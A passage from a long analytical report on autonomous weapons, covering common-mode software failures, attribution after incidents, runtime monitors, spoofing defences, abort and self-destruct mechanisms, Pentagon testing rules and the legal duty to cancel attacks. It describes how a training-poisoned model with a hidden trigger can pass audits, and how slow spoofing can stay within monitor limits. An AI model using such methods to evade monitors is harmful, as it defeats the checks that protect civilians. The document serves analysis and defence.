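The second group will usually look safer. It has no failures in 99 missions out of 100, while the first group has at least one failure in 63 out of 100. A general who compared the two after a dozen missions would probably prefer the second group, even though its weapons can all fail at once.

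The averages are equal only if the fault is triggered by chance. If an enemy triggers it on purpose, the expected number of failures on that day rises from 1 towards 100. Against the first group, the enemy would have to find and exploit the faults one weapon at a time.

Using different software in different weapons makes it less likely that all of them fail together. If the 100 weapons were split evenly among four programs, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, an average of one weapon would still fail, but the chance of losing all 100 would fall to one in 100 million. The chance of losing at least one group of 25 would rise to about 4%. Vignard describes the same trade-off between diversity and common standards. Four programs cost more to test, may not work well together and give an enemy four places to look for a flaw.

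Soldiers can share an error too, for example if headquarters gives a whole battalion the wrong map. But they don't all read the map the same way, and one of them may notice that a building marked as a barracks is a school and radio the others.

### Attack or accident

Inertial drift, a spoofed signal, a mistyped coordinate or a tampered one could each have sent the munition into the haulage yard and left the same crater. Even if the computer survives, comparing its software with the approved version may not reveal the cause. The comparison reveals changes made after approval, but it would miss a model poisoned during training because the approved version would already contain the poisoned model.

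An operator watching the weapon live might not do much better. Vignard asks how operators could know that a weapon is working correctly, and not compromised, when they have lost contact with it. She adds that learning systems sometimes find good solutions that look odd to people. In 2016, for example, experts called one of the program AlphaGo's moves in the board game Go "non-human". Operators who have got used to such surprises can no longer rely on odd behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

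This uncertainty makes responsibility harder to assign. Defense One argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon is responsible for putting it into operation, while the engineers who designed it are responsible for how it selects targets. If the weapon does something unexpected, the operator may fairly claim not to have intended it. The possibility of hacking gives everyone another excuse, even if no hacking occurred. A supplier can blame a hacker for its own bad data, and a government can blame one for its own deliberate attack on civilians. An outsider could test such claims only if the armed force had kept the training data, the model and the mission file from before launch, and was willing to show them.

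Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list data-quality standards, outside audits and liability rules among the possible responses. They concede that few such measures work well today because there is no comprehensive regulation of these weapons. An audit would at least create the records an investigator needs, but an auditor who tested the model only on clean data would pass a poisoned one.

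Vignard expects that after one serious incident a government might ground a whole class of weapons while it investigated whether a malfunction, a human error or an enemy had caused the incident. An enemy may therefore need only one failure, or even a believable rumour of an intrusion, to take those weapons out of the war.

The same doubt creates a danger of escalation. If one state's weapon sinks another's ship, the owner may sincerely say that the weapon was hacked, but the other state has to decide how to respond before anyone can check. Vignard and Defense One also warn of a "flash" conflict, in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. Vignard's mildest example is a biology textbook, normally under $40, whose price rose above $23 million because two booksellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other, although neither had malfunctioned.

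That analogy fits only if both sides let their weapons respond to each other without approval. Two navies' automatic defences might react to each other in a narrow strait, but two loitering munitions searching for trucks do not. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the more modest claim that military AI can worsen existing risks of accidents and inadvertent escalation.

### What has happened so far

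There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of cyber interference making a fielded autonomous weapon attack the wrong target. The closest case involves "1001", Russian software that adapts consumer drones for the war in Ukraine. Almost 200,000 Russian drones had it by March 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported that in July 2025 intruders broke into the servers that distribute the software, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and shut the system down.

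The developers said that the intruders had not altered the software itself. According to an analysis from Tufts University, the developers later checked the versions installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. They had an interest in reassuring their users, and no outsider appears to have confirmed the result. They still told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution, so the breach disrupted the operators' work even if no drone's software had been altered.

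The incident shows that an enemy can reach the route used to update a very large fleet of drones. It does not show that anyone has used such a route to change what a weapon recognizes as a target, and the drones were adapted consumer models not known to be autonomous weapons. Kyiv Post relays a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that it disabled the servers behind Russian drones' friend-or-foe identification and so cut the Russian military off from its drones. If the claim is true, the attack made the drones unusable rather than feeding them false data.

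The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A poisoned model's error looks like any other misclassification, and the warhead may destroy the computer running the model. The attacker would also have reason to keep quiet, because victims who learned of a hidden trigger could replace the model.

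## Detecting misperception while the weapon is running

Because an autonomous weapon cannot check its estimates against the true state of its surroundings, a runtime monitor can only compare one estimate with another, or with a limit that engineers set before launch. It raises an alarm if the estimates differ too much or the limit is exceeded, so it misses any error that affects both estimates equally or stays within the limit. Bulusu's *SoK* argues that no single defence is enough, because each covers only some of the ways a fault can enter. For example, a monitor that checks whether the software runs its instructions in the right order will not detect a false satellite signal.

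### Checking the position

Satellite signals reach a receiver from all over the sky, whereas a jammer or spoofer usually transmits from one place near the ground. Direction-selective antennas use this difference to block interference. They have several small elements, and a signal from one side reaches each element at a slightly different time. The electronics can shift and combine the elements' outputs to cancel almost everything from a chosen direction. An antenna with four elements can cancel three directions, so a jammer in a fourth direction gets through.

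Such an antenna can also reveal spoofing, because the signals of eight satellites should not all arrive from the same direction. The spoofer at White Sands transmitted from a single point, so a suitable antenna could probably have exposed it. An enemy with several transmitters in different places would be harder to detect. Few figures on how well these antennas work in combat are public, and their makers and users have little reason to publish more.

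Encrypted military signals prevent forgery but not jamming or rebroadcast. Civilian receivers gained a weaker form of protection in July 2025, when Europe's Galileo satellites began offering an authentication service. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, calculated from the data with a secret key, and releases the key only afterwards. The receiver then uses the key to recalculate the tag and check that it matches. A spoofer who makes up navigation data cannot produce the right tag in time, because the key is still secret when the tag must be sent. But the tag protects only the content of the signals, and the receiver also uses their arrival times to calculate its position. An attacker who can delay each satellite's genuine signal by a different amount can therefore still shift the calculated position.

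Integrity monitoring uses surplus satellites. For satellite $i$, the receiver measures a distance

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $b$ is the receiver's clock error converted to metres and $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error. The three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns. With five or more satellites, the receiver can find the best fit and see how much error is left over. If one satellite's clock fails and its distance comes out 200 metres too long, no position fits all the measurements well. Five satellites are enough to detect such a fault, and six to work out which satellite caused it. Engineers developed this check for single faults, though. A spoofer who calculates every signal for the same false position gives the receiver measurements that fit almost perfectly, so the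 check catches only clumsy or partial spoofing.

Comparing the satellite position with one from a different kind of navigation can catch a consistent forgery. Inertial navigation is the usual choice, but a spoofer who shifts the position slowly can stay within its drift, just as he can stay within a Kalman filter's gate. A position from terrain images does not drift. Suppose that matching camera images with stored photographs gives a position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and that the standard deviation of a satellite fix is 3 metres. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of about 20.2 metres, and an alarm set at three times that value goes off at 61 metres. In the truck-park example, a spoofer who shifted the position by 10 metres a minute would trigger this alarm after about six minutes, long before the error could take the munition outside the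 permitted square.

The comparison fails when the camera image shows no recognizable ground, for instance at night or over fresh snow. The software may also match the image to a similar-looking village kilometres away, an error that the 20-metre figure does not cover. A drone such as the V2U, which seems to rely on terrain images because of jamming, may have little else to check them against.

Comparisons with inertial sensors or dead reckoning worked well against the abrupt lidar spoofing in Nagata's simulations, but not against the slow drift in the yacht experiment. Bulusu adds that attacks are often intermittent, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary disturbances by statistics alone.

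### Checking the target

Designers can require two types of sensor to agree before the weapon attacks. A plywood truck that fools an ordinary camera will look cold to a thermal one, unless the enemy heats it. But requiring agreement also makes the weapon overlook more real targets. If each sensor recognizes 90% of real army trucks and their errors are independent, both will recognize only 81%. Nor would the requirement protect the grain lorries, since both sensors would correctly identify them as heavy trucks from their heat and shape.

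Another check uses the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The US Air Force tool that Simpson called "confidently wrong" was badly calibrated. A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers divide the raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to percentages. They choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on pictures the model did not train on. With $T = 2$, the combine harvester's raw scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the confidence that it is a tank falls from 84% to 63%. Under an engagement rule that requires 80% confidence, the weapon would then hold fire.

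But scaling never changes which class scores highest, so the model's best answer is still "tank". The chosen $T$ also suits only conditions like those in the pictures developers used to choose it. Simpson's tool might have been well calibrated for oblique views but far too confident about views from above.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe it as a way to notice that a system has left the conditions for which its designers made their safety claims, though they warn that this is hard to recognize in complex surroundings. One method recovers information that softmax discards. Adding up the exponentials of the raw scores and taking the logarithm separates the harvester's two sets of scores, which softmax turned into identical percentages:

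$$\ln(e^{2}+e^{0}+e^{-1}) \approx 2.2$$

$$\ln(e^{-8}+e^{-10}+e^{-11}) \approx -7.8$$

A detector that rejected everything below 0 would flag a harvester with the second set of scores and let through one with the first.

Weitang Liu and colleagues tested this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). They used a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as ships, dogs and trucks, and compared detectors at a setting where each wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures. A detector based on ordinary softmax confidence missed an average of 51% of the unfamiliar pictures, while one based on the new score missed 33%. Extra training on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures cut that to about 3%. Many of the unfamiliar pictures showed textures or house numbers, which look nothing like ships or dogs. An unfamiliar model of lorry looks much more like a known truck,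 so a weapon's detector would probably miss a larger share of unfamiliar objects.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would have let the munition attack the grain lorries, because they look like the heavy trucks in the training data.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 5% may seem low, but a camera takes many pictures a second. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten frames is

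$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

At ten frames a second, a weapon that held fire after any alarm would wrongly break off 40% of its attacks within a second. Designers can reduce this by requiring several alarms in a row, but the monitor then reacts more slowly to a genuinely strange object. The table gives the average delay for two such objects. The detector flags the first in 67% of frames, matching the 33% miss rate in Liu's test, and the second in only 33%.

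| Alarms required | Chance of a false stop in ten frames | Average delay, first object | Average delay, second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 1.5 frames | 3 frames |
| Two in a row | 2% | 4 frames | 12 frames |
| Three in a row | 0.1% | 7 frames | 40 frames |

A munition diving at 50 metres per second that reacted only after three alarms in a row would travel about 35 metres before reacting to the first object and 200 metres before reacting to the second. It might well hit the second object before reacting.

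A long search also raises the risk of false alarms again. In the truck-park example, the camera would take 4,200 pictures during the seven-minute attack window, and the chance of three false alarms in a row at some point would be about 39%.

Real frames are not independent. Successive pictures of the same wet roof are almost identical, so a roof that causes one false alarm will probably cause ten. In the extreme case where all ten frames give the same result, the chance of a false stop is 5% whether the rule requires one alarm or three. Similarly, if the detector misses a strange object in one frame, it may keep missing it until impact.

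Holding fire usually does little harm to the owner of a loitering munition, so its designers can tolerate many false alarms. But a brigade that loses too many targets to false alarms may ask for the monitor to be made less sensitive, or switch it off. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system does immediately after an alarm, how engineers assess the alarm's importance and how they correct its cause.

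### A simple controller that takes over

Under runtime assurance, an alarm changes who or what controls the machine. In an aircraft, for example, a complex controller, possibly a neural network, does the flying while a monitor checks a limit such as a minimum height. If the aircraft is about to break the limit, a much simpler controller takes over. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and the simple controller, which should keep the aircraft safe whatever the complex one does.

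American F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the neural network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It waits this long because pilots who often fly low would not tolerate false alarms. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. But the system uses the aircraft's estimated position to find the right part of the map, so if that position were wrong by 300 metres, it might compare the path with a valley when there was a hill ahead.

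The monitor has to allow for the time that a takeover needs. Or calculates this for a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. Its stopping distance is

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

If something blocks the robot's view, leaving only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor, the monitor should stop the robot even if the planning model predicts with high confidence that the way is free.

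Or generalizes this into a conservative rule, under which the monitor permits an action $a$ only if

$$\max_{s \in U}\; \max_k\; c_k(a,s) \le 0$$

Here $U$ is the set of situations that the evidence leaves possible, and $c_k$ is positive if the action would break constraint $k$ in situation $s$. A single possible violation is enough to block the action. In the truck-park example, this rule would stop the munition under jamming but not after successful spoofing, which leaves $U$ small but excludes the actual situation from it. Barrier functions are a common way of defining such limits, but their mathematics does not establish whether the estimate of the situation is valid, as Or acknowledges.

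The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance, partly because it works even when testers cannot inspect a model's internals. It can also provide backup control if an enemy has corrupted the code. But it makes the system more complex, requires more computing power and adds software that must be verified. According to the guidebook, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge".

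Engineers can state a boundary for height or position, but not for a lorry's military status, because no sensor measures it. A simple verified monitor is therefore much better suited to keeping a munition inside a permitted area than to preventing it from attacking a civilian lorry there.

The takeover can also create hazards. The guidebook cites a 2023 case in which Bowers and Thomas applied a hazard analysis to an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control. A team of experts did the analysis after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests, and found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within safe flight limits was inadequate. Some procedures for transferring control between human and software were ambiguous, and even the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been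 safe.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A monitor also needs a rule for when to end an alarm. In 2026 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, published a proposal for such a rule by Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher. In his example, a loitering munition loses its data link and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. The munition then receives a single clean position fix. If the software restores permission as soon as the signal crosses back over the same threshold, an enemy can influence when the weapon may attack by switching a jammer on and off. A signal close to the threshold may also make the weapon switch repeatedly between permission states, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

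Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The software withdraws a permission as soon as essential evidence fails. It restores the permission only after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, independent evidence confirms it, an operator provides new input, or some combination of these. Oktenli argues that one clean frame should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted evidence. Engineers call this difference between the conditions for withdrawing and restoring hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees but off only at 21, which prevents constant switching around 20.

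He wants designers to specify in advance what evidence each action needs, so that a weapon could lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate or track. A restored permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, and would lapse if the target track, position estimate or model version changed before the attack. The waiting time would vary between weapons, since a defence system under mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition near civilians.

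Oktenli acknowledges the objection that an enemy who knows the weapon won't attack on poor evidence can jam it continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that leaving full permission in place does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." To limit the sanctuary, he would let a jammed weapon continue to sense, move or relay data. It might also still attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

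The reply works better against continuous jamming than against short pulses. If recovery requires 60 seconds of uninterrupted good evidence, an enemy could stop a munition from attacking by jamming it for one second every minute. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming is cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. His rule makes intermittent jamming less useful for provoking a wrong attack, but potentially more useful for protecting a target. That is probably a good trade near civilians. A commander who needs to destroy an air-defence radar may disagree, unless onboard sensors can confirm the target without outside help.

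The rule also depends on a monitor detecting that the evidence has deteriorated. Slow spoofing may never trigger it, and the departure of the army trucks would not trigger it either. Oktenli's proposal includes no test results, and there seems to be no published trial of how many wrong attacks such a rule would prevent or how many intended ones it would block.

### What American testers have to try

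Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule with pulsed interference and plot the permission state over time. He finds that Pentagon rules already require most elements of such a test, but do not explicitly require testers to measure the permission state.

The main rules for weapons with AI are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024). Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The data must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning, attempts to extract information from the model, and evasion, which means deliberately deceiving the AI, for example with adversarial inputs. Testers must consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors.

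For weapons already in service, the manual also requires testers to support monitoring that can raise an alert or disengage the system, and a way to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. Testers must also make it possible to detect input data changes in time.

Manual 5000.101 does not mention spoofing by name, although attacks on sensors would seem to include it. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), covers hostile electronic attack on military systems in general. It requires test plans to describe the enemy's capabilities, how testers will measure the loss of performance, and how they will test the system's response and recovery. Public safety limits how realistic these tests can be. The manual gives the example of jamming GPS on a range, which can disrupt the navigation of nearby airliners.

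These rules specify what to test, and Manual 5000.101 leaves the performance metrics to each programme instead of setting a maximum false-alarm rate for all weapons. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature. The Pentagon's testing director can also approve exceptions for the major programmes the office oversees. A weapon can therefore complete all the required tests without the public learning how often attacks on it succeeded. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), published under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, adds procedures for cyber tests during development.

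Testing before deployment cannot rule out rare failures, for the reasons behind the rule of three. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, complete testing is often impossible, and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The guidebook recommends continuing to test after the weapon enters service, using red teams, groups of testers who play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail.

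DARPA is trying to build such a team for AI on the battlefield. Its official programme page, *SABER*, explains that researchers have demonstrated adversarial attacks mostly in simulations or well-controlled physical settings, and that the security risks of AI systems in real operations therefore "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory attackers often have complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, which a real enemy may lack.

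DARPA's SABER programme should last 24 months. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, it begins with four months of planning and nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeats the exercises with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the magazine that security work had focused too much on the model, although an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. In a question included in the same document, a bidder described the ground vehicle as having colour cameras and lidar, and the drone as having colour and thermal cameras.

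The contractor Kitware says it is developing physical attacks for the programme, and SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract for BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. DARPA has published the programme's aims, schedule and answers to bidders, but apparently no attack success rates. It may keep those secret, since a list of methods that work against American vehicles would help an enemy. Bastian mentioned using the ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate casualties, so the first results may reveal more about how to mislead a vehicle's navigation than about how to make a weapon choose the wrong target.

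## Aborting, self-destruction and limits on time and area

A monitor's alarm prevents an unintended engagement only if the weapon can still break off in time. Some ways of stopping it require a person and a working radio link. Others require only a timer or a battery, but these cannot react to events. If a munition's permission expires at minute 45, the timer does not protect a driver who walks up to the target at minute 44.

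### Ways of ending an attack

| Means | A weapon that has it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wave-off | Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition whose operator can call off a dive and choose again | A link in both directions, an attentive operator, room to turn |
| Diversion to a safe point | Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile that can fly to a preset crash point if it fails to recognize its target | A correct position, and a crash point that is still empty |
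| Return or loiter | Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that can resume circling, or fly back and land | Fuel, navigation and a place to land |
| Self-destruction | SMArt 155, a German artillery shell whose two submunitions search for vehicles as they fall and explode if they find none | A fuze that works in the field, and nobody close by |
| Self-deactivation | Gator, an American air-dropped mine that stops working when its battery runs down | A battery with a known maximum life |
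| Expiry by time or area | Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can confine its search to a set area and destroy itself if it finds nothing there | A clock and a correct position |

These descriptions come mostly from the manufacturers and owners, and there are few public figures on how often any of the functions works in combat. Not all of the weapons are autonomous. The Switchblade's operator picks the target, for example. The SMArt submunitions find their own targets but have only seconds to do so.

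A weapon can divert without a link if its own software triggers the diversion, as Storm Shadow's does when the view ahead does not match its stored image. This check would not have protected the grain lorries in the truck-park example, because they matched the profile. Any navigation error also shifts the crash point. If the munition is 300 metres east of its estimated position, it will come down 300 metres east of the field that the planner chose, so the field needs more than 300 metres of empty land around it.

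Self-deactivation is the least demanding method, but it leaves the explosive in the mine. People can walk past a deactivated mine more safely, though a child who picks it up may still set it off.

Limits on time and area reduce how many civilians the weapon can encounter. Suppose 12 civilian lorries an hour drive into each square kilometre. A munition that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour will meet about 24 new lorries. With the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier, it has a 38% chance of mistaking at least one of them for a target. If the operator allows only 1 square kilometre and ten minutes, it will meet about two new lorries, and the chance falls to 4%. These limits work even if nobody detects a problem or sends a command. However, the munition will also miss any army truck that arrives after the ten minutes are up.

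### A person who appears eight seconds before impact

Suppose a person walks into the target area 8 seconds before a diving munition is due to hit it. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs 3 seconds to notice the person and 3 more to decide whether to abort. The abort command takes another half second to arrive, and the munition needs 2 seconds to turn far enough away. These steps take 9 seconds in total, so the abort comes one second too late.

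The command reaches the munition one second before impact, and the munition obeys it. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, or about twice the acceleration of gravity, its sideways movement in a time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times t^2$$

The weapon would move 40 metres off course in 2 seconds but only 10 metres in 1 second, in which case the warhead would still explode close enough to kill the person. The operator's log would show a successful abort command.

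The point of no return is therefore 9 seconds, or 450 metres, before impact. Designers can move it closer to the target, for example by having the munition explode in the air instead of turning. This may shorten the last step from 2 seconds to 0.2, which reduces the total to 7.2 seconds. The munition then explodes 40 metres short of the target, which is better than a direct hit, but fragments can still reach people on the ground.

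Onboard software could detect the person and break off the attack without asking anyone. If detection took 3 seconds and the turn took 2, the munition would finish turning 3 seconds before the planned impact. Finland's delegate told the CCW's expert group that every weapon has a point beyond which an attack can no longer be aborted, but that onboard intelligence could abort at any point of the authorized operation (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The claim about onboard intelligence seems too optimistic, because software still cannot make a munition turn 40 metres in less than 2 seconds. The software also has to recognize the person, and the detector in the exercise with the Marines missed all eight of them.

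The 9 seconds are an average, and a tired operator may take much longer. If the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, 31% of aborts will finish within 8 seconds. For 95% of them to succeed, the person would have to appear at least 12.3 seconds before impact.

Some risk remains however good the data link is. If people arrive at the target at random, on average one every two minutes, there is a 7% chance that somebody will arrive in the last 9 seconds. Onboard detection cuts that to 4%. At a busy petrol station both figures would be much higher, and choosing a quieter target or hour would probably save more lives than using a faster data link.

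### When the enemy jams the abort link

A wave-off works only if the command reaches the weapon. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses its link, and the enemy can influence how often that happens.

Suppose a brigade launches 100 munitions, the enemy jams the links of 80, and in 5% of flights something happens that would make the operator abort. If the jammed munitions carry on, 4 of them hit something the operator would have spared and 76 make the intended attack. If they abort whenever they lose the link, the brigade avoids the 4 wrong attacks but also loses the 76 intended ones, or 19 for each wrong attack avoided.

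A commander might accept that exchange in a city and refuse it against warships far out at sea. The enemy also would not keep jamming at 80%. Once he learned that jamming made the munitions turn away, he would jam as many as he could. This is the sanctuary objection to weapons that lose permissions when their evidence gets worse. If jamming did not stop the munitions, he would have less reason to jam near his own towns, because it would prevent the operator from sparing the civilians there.

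Russia's Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia operate without a communications link, so they need no rule for what to do if the link is lost. By contrast, China's delegate told the expert group that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they are disconnected.

A compromise is to require regular renewal of permission. The operator's station sends an authorization every second, and the munition breaks off the attack if none arrives for a set time. If ordinary interference destroys 30% of the messages at random, a munition that waits 5 seconds has a 98% chance of breaking off needlessly during a 40-minute flight. A 10-second wait reduces that chance to about 1%. But the abort in the previous example takes 9 seconds, so an enemy who starts jamming 9 seconds before impact can block it without triggering the 10-second rule. Real interference also comes in bursts, which would require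 a longer wait.

Designers can vary the response to a lost link with the stage of the flight. A munition that loses its link while circling can keep circling, which uses fuel but has few other drawbacks. During the dive it must either continue or climb away, and if it climbs away, an enemy can easily protect a target with a short burst of jamming. Any fallback that involves flying somewhere also needs navigation, and an enemy who jams the link will often jam satellite signals too.

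An abort channel also gives an enemy a way to interfere with the weapon. An enemy who can imitate the abort command can stop every munition. He might not need to understand the command if he can record a real one and resend it. Cryptography can prevent both attacks if each command carries a code that only the owner can calculate and a number that the munition accepts only once. The owner then has to protect the keys used to calculate the codes. If all the munitions share a key, an enemy who extracts it from an unexploded munition can stop the rest, so each munition should have its own.

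The harm a forged command can do depends on which commands the munition accepts. If it accepts only "stop", the worst result is a lost attack. If it also accepts new coordinates, an intruder could send it to a hospital. A command to explode in the air is also dangerous, because an enemy might send it while the munition is still above the side that launched it. American ballistic missiles carry a radio-controlled destruct system on test flights but not when deployed. One long-standing objection to fitting it to deployed missiles is that an enemy might learn the signal.

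### Self-destruction rates for mines and bomblets

Armed forces have decades of experience with weapons that are supposed to disable themselves. The best-known numerical standard is in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby traps. The standard covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

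For 10,000 mines, this allows 1,000 to remain unexploded after a month but only 10 to remain active after four months. If self-destruction fails in exactly 10% of the mines, the backup may fail in only 1% of those, because

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

A backup that failed in 1% of all mines would meet this limit only if its failures were independent of the self-destruct failures. Independence is plausible when the backup is a battery running down, because the mine needs electricity to function as a mine and no battery lasts forever. Corroded wiring that stops the self-destruct circuit may well disable the mine too.

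The Protocol sets a design standard but gives no evidence that mines meet it in the field. It sets no percentages for scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. For these, Article 6(3) requires self-destruction or self-neutralization "to the extent feasible", with a backup meant to disable the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose.

The M85, a small Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter in large numbers, is the best-known case of field results contradicting a specification. The version with a self-destruct fuze was supposed to leave fewer than 1% as dangerous duds. Israel fired it into southern Lebanon in 2006, and *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, 2007) reports field evidence pointing to failure rates of 5 to 10%. One type of shell carried 49 bomblets, so 100 shells would leave about 49 duds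 at a 1% failure rate and 490 at 10%.

The field rate is an estimate, because investigators have to work out how many bomblets landed at a site, and some duds are hidden in soil or have already been removed. But these uncertainties could hardly account for the difference between 1% and 10%.

Testers could have fired enough bomblets to establish a 1% failure rate on a test range, since the rule of three requires only 300 without a failure. The problem was probably the range itself, because bomblets land differently on hard, level ground than on soft earth, slopes and orchards. The self-destruct delay also seems to have depended on the fuze arming properly as the bomblet fell. If it did not arm, the self-destruct device failed along with the main fuze.

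The M85's failure rate of 5 to 10% cannot be used to estimate how often a software abort would fail. An onboard abort may fail far more often because it must first recognize a person or a wrong position, whereas a fuze needs no information about its surroundings. A software fault can also disable the abort in every munition at once, while bomblet failures are spread fairly evenly over thousands of items. However, developers can correct software after a bad result, which is impossible with a bomblet that has already landed.

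Still, if field conditions multiplied the failure rate of a simple mechanical device by five or ten, a ministry should be cautious about a 99% success rate for aborts that a manufacturer measured on its own range. An abort function that shares a camera, computer or power supply with the attack may also fail for the same reason the attack goes wrong. For a loitering munition, the closest equivalent to the mine's battery would be a fuel load too small to keep it in the air much beyond its permitted time. The munition would still have to come down somewhere, so it would also need a way to make the warhead safe.

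Self-destruction mostly deals with what happens after an attack fails. A mine that reliably explodes on day 30 can still kill a farmer on day 2. The SMArt submunition destroys itself only when it has found nothing to attack, so neither function would have protected the grain lorries.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Under paragraph 2(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Most states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. The ICRC considers the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack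 binding on all states as customary law.

The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves it unclear who must be able to see the change. When the grain lorries arrived at the truck park, anyone watching would have seen the change, but the operator could not. One reading is that nobody broke the rule, because nobody knew. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and artillery is lawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place the crew chose, whereas the loitering munition had 40 minutes in which the situation could change. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC argues, the duty to cancel applies for all of that time, and a commander who chooses a weapon he can neither watch nor stop makes that duty almost impossible to fulfil.

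In Geneva in September 2026, Norway objected to a draft that seemed to treat a judgement before activation as sufficient. It pointed out that the constant care required by Article 57 can mean reassessing the attack as circumstances change, and that people must then be able to apply their new judgement to the weapon. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care from capacity, because a commander may take every care before launch and still be unable to act afterwards.

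Singapore had already objected to wording from Ireland under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It said that this seemed to contradict autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is good for an interceptor but weak for a munition that circles for most of an hour. Norway answered that a person should be able to act whenever the law required a new judgement, but did not need constant direct control. This still excludes munitions with no link and no onboard abort, because they cannot respond to a new judgement.

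Under the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must end it or get more input from an operator before continuing. According to Oktenli's Modern War Institute article, the 2012 version mentioned only a time limit, while the current one adds geographic, environmental and operational limits. The 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if they lost communications.

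If the munition in the truck-park example had found no lorry by minute 45, the directive would have required it to abort or get instructions from an operator. Under jamming it cannot reach an operator, so it would have to abort. But the rule works only when the system detects that it is outside its limits, which a successfully spoofed munition does not. The directive is also a policy that the Pentagon can change, and it is unclear whether this rule will survive the rewrite President Trump ordered in June 2026.

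### Negotiating an abort rule in Geneva

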